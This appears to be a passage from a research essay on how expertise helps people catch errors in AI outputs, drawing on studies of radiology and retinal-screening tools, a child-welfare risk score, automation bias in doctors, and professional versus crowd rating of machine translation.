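The disappointing trials did not decide which tools the hospital kept. The bone age, brain tumour and chest X-ray tools moved forward, while the two breast tools stalled, even though they were the only ones whose developers had used biopsies. The managers thought their existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". The chest tool only sorted the queue, so a false alarm would move a patient up it, and a radiologist would still make the diagnosis. The managers cared about label quality, how serious an error would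 be and how good the current method was.

### The retinal screening system in Thai clinics

In Thailand, people who had not made the expert labels found the problems with Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a wait of up to ten weeks. Google's system could, in principle, read a photograph in under ten minutes.

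The system had already done well on Thai photographs. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested it on stored images from 7,517 patients in the national screening programme, with a panel of international retinal specialists deciding the correct grades. It detected 97% of the images that needed referral, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. The programme's own graders detected 74%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Those graders were ophthalmologists in seven regions, nurses in five and a technician in one. Each graded only their own region's images, so the figures can't show whether the doctors did better than the nurses.

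The system's 97% detection rate is probably too high. The specialists mostly checked images that the system or the grader had flagged, so they saw few that neither had flagged. The researchers estimated from a sample of cases on which the two agreed that a full check would have lowered the system's detection rate to 86% and the graders' to 61%. They also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (about 15%) that the grader, the system or both had classed as unreadable, and acknowledged that this might have inflated the system's performance.

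For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched and interviewed nurses using the system in 11 clinics. The fieldwork lasted eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff had to tell patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

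As a rough calculation, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 120 have disease that needs a referral, close to the proportion in the Thai images. If the system rejects a fifth of the 1,000 regardless of health, 176 of the 200 people rejected are healthy. It reads the images of the other 704 healthy people, and a 4% false-alarm rate means 28 of them are referred unnecessarily. The rejections, which the published false-alarm rate doesn't include, therefore send about six times as many healthy people to a specialist as the false alarms do.

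Referring every patient with an unreadable image is medically cautious, but it works poorly for someone who has no car and can't take another day off work. The nurses noticed this quickly because they had to deal with the patients. The researchers later changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images, together with the patients' records, before anyone had to travel.

It is less clear that the nurses were right about the images themselves. They believed that some of the rejected photographs showed no disease, but no one has published figures on how often that was true. In the earlier validation, specialists reviewed a sample of images on which the system and the regional graders disagreed about readability, and agreed with the system on 71% of them. One nurse told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." This could be tacit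 knowledge as Polanyi described it, or the nurse may never have learned the severity scale. Several nurses complained that doctors dismissed their readings, and hoped the system would prove them right.

The system's readings remained accurate in working clinics. Ruamviboonsuk also led a prospective trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, in which the system detected 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease and local retina specialists 85%, with almost identical false-alarm rates. In a commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the accuracy figures but called the practical benefits "implied but unproven". They pointed out that the programme's regular graders are not retina specialists, and that patients with a positive result might have nowhere to get treated. A later review, Retinal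 Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand were rejected.

### Evidence from recent field evaluations

Both studies are old, and their tools could only classify or outline images. Chatbots have since shown a similar gap between tests and use. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used either a language model or, in the control group, other sources to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. Models that had done well on benchmarks did much worse with these users, who often didn't know what information to provide. Small changes in wording also produced very different answers. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified conditions with 95% accuracy in the lab, but volunteers got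 worse results from them than from a Google search.

The test cases may have made the task easier because their writers had already used some of a doctor's know-how to choose the relevant symptoms and leave out most of the distractions. In a real consultation, the doctor has to do that while the patient talks. BMJ Future Health (2026) makes a similar point about a study in which only 43% of chatbots' advice on what to do next was correct. It argues that constructed cases usually have a right answer, but real patients more often have symptoms that fit several diagnoses.

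Breast screening is the best evidence against a general pattern of failure. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes two studies in which Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader, with no significant difference in false alarms. One of the studies followed up for only three months to establish who had cancer, which is too short to catch many misses. A Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. This comes closer to the long-term evidence that the managers in the American hospital had wanted. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI support,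 though that difference could be due to chance.

### Whether a better test would have been enough

Developers tested the earlier tools on one kind of image or in one kind of setting, and hospitals used them in another. This mismatch may explain the failures better than missing know-how does. The brain tumour tool was trained on clean, research-grade scans, and according to one manager, it marked half the scalp as tumour at the hospital. A person doesn't need decades of practice to see that error, and a test on ordinary hospital scans would have exposed it.

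The hospital's trials were in effect that kind of test. They compared the tools' outputs mostly with radiologists' labels, as developers often do, and the poor results appeared before anyone discussed how radiologists work in practice. A conventional comparison on local cases therefore revealed the failures, and know-how later helped the managers explain them.

This explanation fits the Thai study even better. If the validation had counted every unreadable image as a failure to give a result, its headline figures would have shown the problem. Timing uploads over a clinic's internet connection would have revealed how slow they were. Researchers still leave such problems out, even when they set out to test a tool under realistic conditions. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) used photographs that nurses had taken during routine screening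 at a Spanish hospital, but kept only the readable ones.

Developers can also train a system on images like those it will read. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a system built for photographs that field workers in India took with handheld cameras, without dilating patients' pupils. The system reached clinically acceptable accuracy, while systems designed for conditions in rich countries do significantly worse on such images. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* draws on the company's own screening work and similarly recommends training data that reflect the variety of real patients and image quality.

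Some of what the labels left out was knowledge that anyone could write down, such as "compare the mammogram with the previous one" or "use this hospital's atlas". Before the chest X-ray trial, the managers made a local decision, also easy to state, to reclassify enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue. How a radiologist weighs a slight change between two mammograms may well be tacit, but nobody measured how much it mattered.

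Practitioners' knowledge is still useful for designing the test. A nurse in the clinic is more likely than a retinal specialist abroad to think of including dark rooms, slow connections and patients who can't come back the next day. A pilot would reveal these problems even if nobody had anticipated them, but only after some patients had made a wasted trip.

Better test images would help less with bone age and brain tumours, where there is no agreed answer to test against. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026) explains that "ground truth" in remote sensing has meant direct measurement at ground level, rather than interpretation of data collected from a distance. A biopsy comes close to direct measurement, but the average of three radiologists' opinions about a hand is still interpretation, and collecting more local X-rays would only add more opinions. The argument that labels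 leave out know-how is strongest when doctors then have to decide whether an answer is good enough to act on.

An experiment on mammograms could help settle how much know-how matters. Experienced radiologists would label the same cases twice, once from a single image and once with earlier images and the patient's records. Researchers would compare both sets of labels with biopsies and at least a year of follow-up, and count how many of the tool's errors each set exposed. Trainees would do the same, because extra records might help anyone. If the records helped experienced radiologists much more than trainees, the benefit would come from knowing how to use them.

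## Call screeners, doctors and lay people who received faulty advice

The radiology managers could compare a tool's output with their colleagues' readings before anyone relied on it. In daily use, people often see a machine's advice before they have decided for themselves, so to catch an error they must resist the advice. They can fail by acting on wrong advice (an error of *commission*) or by doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of *omission*). Both are forms of automation bias. Psychologists have also found the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make a mistake. Someone who ignores all advice will reject every wrong suggestion, so resistance is evidence of skill only if the same person accepts most of the correct advice.

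### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to end up in care or be the subject of another call. It converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for the risk of going into care, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but a screener can still drop it with a supervisor's approval.

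For a time, some of these scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros instead of information, so a family with a long history of contact with child welfare could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later reran the model and compared the scores screeners had seen with those they should have seen. The recalculation isn't perfect, because some facts, such as which adult was the suspected abuser, had changed since the calls. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

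The screeners clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but among those that qualified for the mandatory label on the recalculated scores, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They dropped 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. (The 34% includes the mistakes, so the gap between right and wrong labels must be somewhat wider than nine points.)

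The screeners did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. If dropping a case counts as flagging its mandatory label as wrong, and investigating a case counts as flagging its score as too low, the screeners had a d′ of at least 0.24 for the wrong labels and about 0.78 for the low scores. The teachers in *EduPanel* had a d′ of about 1.13. The comparison is rough because a screener may have a good reason to drop a correctly scored case, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

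The recalculated score is only a better estimate of risk, so a screener who agreed with it wasn't necessarily right. Social workers' findings from their visits are more independent evidence. In the 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

### What the screeners knew that the tool didn't

The screeners had heard the call, and they could open the records that the tool was misreading, which still showed the family's history correctly. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they were used to reading the raw files. Feedback on predictions about a family is slow and patchy, and research gives no reason to expect reliable intuition under those conditions. Better information is therefore a more likely explanation than a trained instinct for bad scores.

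Another agency arranged its meetings so that staff would always have this extra information. In the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), staff heard the full account of the call read aloud before anyone consulted the score. The team then had to decide unanimously. The tool could not use the account because the text of the calls never reached the state's servers.

It's less clear whether the Allegheny screeners noticed that the scores were wrong. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If the Allegheny screeners did the same, many of them would have used the call and the records to judge a case with a score of 12, and made the right decision without suspecting the score.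 That protects the child just as well, but it doesn't show that the screeners could pick out the faulty scores in a list, which is closer to what a rater does.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. A follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job without the tool. This fits the idea that practice without the tool makes people more independent of it. However, the senior screeners were also far more likely to investigate at any given score, so some of the difference may be caution. Following the score closely is also good when the score is right.

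*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes later research which found that screeners received very little information about how the tool worked, came to think it unreliable, and made a collaborative game of figuring it out. Another study it summarizes found that relying on the tool's scores alone would have led to racially biased decisions, and that screeners reduced the bias by overruling the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no significant effect of the tool on racial disparities in either direction.

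### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested people who had much less information, only a photograph and the AI's suggestion. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier advised them, and the researchers chose the photographs so that its advice was right on ten and wrong on two.

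Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early language model that can read images. Overall, AI advice raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What people saw with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
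|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The gains and losses grow together, and the losses are between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gains in every row. This suggests that the explanations made people more willing to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever the classifier had predicted. When the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, the explanation cited its mismatched halves. People with no medical background had little basis for disputing that. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

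Even so, the written explanations produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, lay people would do better with these explanations than without the AI whenever it was right more than about 61% of the time. They would do better than people who saw only the AI's confidence whenever it was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer might therefore choose the explanations to improve users' overall accuracy, but should not choose them if users need to catch the AI's errors.

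The doctors had a harder task. The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years' experience, to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. The doctors' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice had almost no measurable effect on their accuracy. They gained least from the language model's explanations, although the differences between explanations could be due to chance.

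In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the contrast to how the two groups use the AI's explanation. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because the doctors' accuracy, at 11.5%, had little room to fall.

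If the doctors had adopted 32% of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong, their overall accuracy would have risen to about 33%, as it did. Their accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong would have fallen only from 11.5% to about 8%, assuming those cases were no harder for them than the rest. Each kind of explanation went to about 38 doctors, who each saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so the study could easily have missed a drop that small. A doctor who swapped their own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong one would also have counted as unaffected.

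Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments aren't directly comparable. They also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is better evidence that expertise protects people from faulty advice, but it can't separate the effect of the degree from that of years of practice, because the doctors differed from the students in both.

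The study also classed people as "deferential" if all their correct answers were on cases where the AI was right, and more students than doctors fell into this group. This label partly reflects how much people know about skin disease, because a doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still get both of two wrong-advice cases wrong 78% of the time. With that caveat, the order also seemed to matter. The share of doctors classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice.

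### Trials in which wrong advice misled doctors

Doctors do follow wrong advice when they would otherwise get more of the answers right. In a 2025 study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

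Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. That is an average over all six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. The sound-advice group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, far above the 11.5% for Xu's doctors working alone.

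The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done on their own. It also included only physicians who had taken the course, which may have helped them but didn't fully protect them from the wrong advice.

A second trial from the same line of research, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. They received recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light summarising three other language models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the control group. The other models in effect did part of the error-catching, so the result doesn't mean that the physicians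 became better at spotting errors unaided.

The largest effect of wrong advice comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. Some of the gap between the two conditions will reflect the benefit of correct suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones.

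Those readers knew that they were in a study, and the AI was imaginary. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites evidence about automated readings of real electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The clinicians presumably rejected the other three quarters, a much better record than in the mammography experiment. They could usually look at the trace and the patient, and they had not just seen ten correct readings in a row.

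Written explanations don't always weaken a doctor's judgement. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4, including the errors it naturally made. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis or a list of five possibilities. This result may differ from the skin study's because GPT-4 was explaining its own diagnosis, while GPT-4V had to justify another system's prediction. The radiologists may also have known enough to check each step.

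### Whether experience predicts who benefits

A larger study gives less reason than the mammography experiment to recruit the most experienced people to resist bad advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Years of experience, specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, and a model that combined the three did no better. Radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by an average of 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.09 for those predicted to benefit less.

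The two results conflict less than they appear to. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI, which combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. An experienced radiologist who resists both could show the same overall effect as a novice who accepts both. Their measure of familiarity with AI was also crude, since it recorded only whether a radiologist had used AI tools at all. It is weak evidence about people who have spent months learning how one system tends to behave.

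The size of the AI's errors affected accuracy more than who was reading did. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' own estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates got worse by about 17 points. Many radiologists therefore failed to notice even errors this large. Such errors were rare, affecting 371 judgements, compared with more than 176,000 in the group where the AI was most accurate. Overestimates of disease did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

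Unaided skill didn't predict who benefited from the AI either, although the better radiologists generally still performed better with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that senior doctors using AI outperformed junior ones, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. Testing raters on the task might therefore be a better way to choose them than asking how long they have been doing it.

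Yu and colleagues showed how such a test can mislead by deliberately using the same X-rays to measure both skill and gain, which made weaker radiologists appear to gain much more from AI. A radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better on the second attempt, with or without help. In the researchers' main analysis, which measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, the pattern was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues' finding that deferential people had been less accurate to begin with may have a similar weakness, because both measurements came from the same 12 photographs. Anyone who happened to recognise the two moles that fooled the AI, and stuck to their answer, would score higher at the start and also be less likely to be classed as deferential.

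### Noticing an error without acting on it

Most of these studies recorded only people's final decisions. In *EduPanel*, Dong and colleagues measured separately whether teachers noticed an error and whether they acted on it. The teachers first scored each video without the AI. They then saw its scores and comments, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had warned them that the assistant could be wrong.

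The 44% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate given earlier are based on whether teachers said they disagreed with the AI. But teachers revised their own scores only 21% of the time when the AI's score had been altered, and 17% of the time when it was roughly right. Leaving a score alone was often correct, because a teacher who has fairly given a video 4 out of 5 has no reason to change that score after seeing that the AI gave it 1.

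The altered scores misled very few people. The teachers had 312 chances to revise a score after seeing an altered one, and did so about 66 times. Only 17% of those revisions, or about 11, moved towards the false score. This is a much better result than in the mammography experiment, and committing to a score first probably helped. But the teachers may also have been slow to accept good advice. Where the scores were unaltered, their average error fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale.

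Final decisions can therefore hide what people noticed. An Allegheny screener who doubted a mandatory label, but didn't want to ask a supervisor for permission to drop the case, looks the same in the county's data as one who suspected nothing. If many screeners did this, the 43% of wrong labels that they overruled understates how many they recognised. Likewise, a physician who doubted ChatGPT's diagnosis but wrote it down anyway looks the same as one who had no doubts. A company that pays raters to flag errors can use such doubts if it asks raters about them separately from the final answer.

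## Machine translation judged by professional translators and by crowd workers

Translation allows a cleaner comparison of raters than medicine or social work, because for years researchers have had different groups of people rate the same machine output. A rater who reads both languages can also check almost every word against the original text, although there is no answer key because most sentences have many good translations. Many of the ratings come from WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, whose organisers at first had the competing researchers rate the translations and later also used crowd workers.

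### How professionals mark errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reused news articles from the 2020 competition, split into segments of a sentence or more. There were 1,418 segments for English to German and 2,000 for Chinese to English, each with ten translations. People wrote three of the ten German translations and two of the ten English ones.

For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted each error, up to five per segment, and gave it a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error, which could mislead the reader, adds 5 points to the score, and most minor errors add 1. Minor punctuation errors add 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark gets 25. A sentence with a misleading mistranslation, an awkward phrase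 and the wrong kind of quotation mark would score 6.1. The weights are a matter of judgement. The MQM standard recommends 10 for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and found that 5 best combined stable rankings with clear differences between systems.

The two ordinary human translations into German averaged 0.83 error points per segment, and the machine translations averaged 2.41. Mistranslated words and phrases made up about 63% of that gap. The human translators did worse than the machines only in adding things that weren't in the original.

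The professional translators differed in how they marked errors. The strictest of the six German raters gave 45% more penalty points than the most lenient, and for Chinese to English the difference was 79%. One German rater often marked phrases as awkward, while another hardly ever did.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

WMT's official ratings produced a very different ranking from these error scores, but WMT had used different raters and a different method, so either could have caused the difference. Freitag and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers, and a separate group of six professionals per language pair, to score every translation on the same scale from 0 to 6. A 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, and a 4 means most of the meaning survives with few grammar mistakes. All the raters were native speakers of the language they were judging and could see the rest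 of the document. The table gives the average scores for English to German alongside the error points.

| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human P (a paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Tencent | 5.06 | 3.77 | 2.35 |
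| eTranslation | 5.02 | 3.68 | 2.33 |
| Huoshan | 5.00 | 3.65 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 4.95 | 3.60 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' average scores range from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' range from 3.32 to 5.16. The difference is partly due to the crowd's leniency, which doesn't necessarily mean they were worse at telling good translations from bad. But leniency alone wouldn't change the ranking, and the crowd ranked the best machine system (5.11) above the weakest human translation (5.04). The professionals ranked it clearly below (3.95 against 4.32).

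The crowd's gap of 0.07 points could be due to chance. Each crowd average uses one rating per segment, so if single ratings typically vary by about a point, the gap is just under two standard errors. Even so, the crowd missed the 0.37-point gap that the professionals found in the opposite direction.

The human translation that the crowd underrated was a paraphrase. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. If so, the crowd not only let machine errors pass but also marked down good translations for being less literal. Crowd workers weren't the only ones to mark down the paraphrase, since the mixture of researchers and translators who rated the German texts for WMT had ranked it last of all ten translations.

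In German, the crowd workers ranked the seven machine systems in the same order as the professionals, except that they swapped OPPO and Tencent. A company that only wanted to know which of those systems was best could have saved the cost of hiring professionals.

For Chinese to English, the crowd workers gave their highest score to a machine system that the professional translators ranked seventh, and they scored one of the two human translations below five machine systems. The professionals' scores for the eight machine systems were within 0.14 points of each other, so the order of those systems means little, but the professionals scored both human translations at least 0.26 points above the best machine system.

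These results don't prove that the professionals were right, because the error points also came from professional translators, who may share the same tastes and may dislike a machine's style when they recognise it. But the translators who marked the errors had to highlight and classify each one, and the two separate groups of professionals ranked the ten translations almost identically in both languages.

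The two groups agreed much less about single segments. Kendall's tau between their segment scores was only about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, the groups ordered about three in four pairs of segments the same way. A ranking of systems is reliable because it averages over many segments. Freitag and colleagues estimated that getting close to the full study's ranking takes about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Most of the automatic scoring programs they tested came closer to the professionals' ranking than WMT's human raters had.

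### The errors that non-professionals let pass

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) summarises an earlier comparison by Castilho and colleagues that covered 11 languages. In that comparison, crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks for fluency and accuracy than professional translators did. The crowd workers also changed very little when asked to correct the text. One suggested reason is that people without training in translation accept a hard-to-fix sentence because they can't think of anything better.

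Toral and colleagues recruited two professional Chinese-to-English translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. All five ranked three translations of each sentence, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google's. The paper gives examples in which the human translation was wrong. One Chinese sentence was about the makeover of a factory loft, but the human translator left out the loft and wrote about the design of the building. Both professionals and two of the researchers ranked this translation below Microsoft's, and the third researcher ranked the two as equal.

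In a longer passage about an event at a library, the human translator omitted "downtown" and "history" and described the viewers as participants. Both professionals again preferred Microsoft's version. Two researchers saw no difference, but the third ranked the human version below both machine translations. Toral and colleagues take these cases as signs that non-professionals tolerate errors more than professionals do, but the researchers were at least as strict as the professionals in three of the six judgements.

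Knowing the original language makes a clearer difference. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty. One faulty translation turned a sentence about stepping on letters and signs into an instruction to write them. The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every type, while the 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning.

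The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither, although English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences in the researchers' initial tests. Each visitor saw only two faulty translations, so the study could have missed a weak ability to spot errors in this small group. A fluent mistranslation would be even harder for them to catch, because the English would show no sign of the error.

### The dispute over human parity

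In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored its translations and professional ones from 0 to 100, and the scores did not differ significantly. Toral and colleagues tested the claim by having their five raters rank the same translations. They then converted the rankings for texts originally written in Chinese into scores, where a larger gap means that raters preferred one version more consistently. Among the professional translators, the human translations scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. Among the raters who were researchers, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant.

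This supports the idea that the parity claim depended on who rated the translations, but the comparison involved only five people and was not quite fair. One of the two professionals was a native English speaker, while all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so some of the difference could come from having grown up with English, the language of the translations. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) report the same result in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, but from the same five people, so it isn't a second confirmation.

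The choice of texts also affected the results. About half of Microsoft's Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and so easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' original scores for only the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations scored about five points higher than the machine's on the 100-point scale. The crowd workers had therefore noticed some of the difference, but including the sentences translated from English had obscured it in the overall scores.

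Even professional translators missed errors in machine translations when they saw only single sentences. Läubli and colleagues asked a new group of professionals to choose between Microsoft's machine translations and the human ones. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When judging whole articles, they preferred the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%.

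The translators couldn't use much of their skill on isolated sentences, just as the radiologists couldn't when they labelled mammograms without the patient's earlier ones. In an article about a festival in Hong Kong, for example, Microsoft's system called the festival the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence may think the festival is about pythons.

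Microsoft's machine translations seem to have been worse than the human ones. A bilingual member of Läubli's team, who didn't know which version was which, found at least one error in 118 of 150 machine-translated sentences and in 81 of the human ones. The organisers of WMT have since given raters more of the surrounding text and stopped using source texts that were themselves translations.

### Literary translation

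Translators of novels have more freedom than translators of news, so errors in their work are harder to define. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared the judgments of four students of linguistics or translation with those of four professional translators, two of whom had published literary translations. On a scale from 0 to 6, the professionals scored the published human translation above the leading machine versions in 94.4% of cases, while the students did so in about 42%.

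The same students did much better when they only had to pick the best and worst of four or five versions. They preferred the human translation about 81% of the time, so they could see a difference that did not show in their scores. A company without professional translators might therefore gain a lot by asking its raters to compare translations side by side.

The gap on the 0 to 6 scale may also exaggerate the effect of expertise. The professionals scored only the stronger versions, whereas the students scored all of them. Seeing many poor translations may have led the students to give similarly high marks to all the decent ones. The study also counts a preference for the human version as the right answer, which is reasonable for published books but won't always be correct.

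Ordinary readers struggle to tell human and machine translations of novels apart. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with versions by a system built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each reader read about 30 pages of both translations for two books. They preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be due to chance, and correctly identified the machine version in only 17.

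They mostly seem to have assumed that the better translation was the human one, guessing so in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Some relied on popular beliefs about AI, such as that it overuses dashes or avoids swearing, which led to wrong guesses about half the time.

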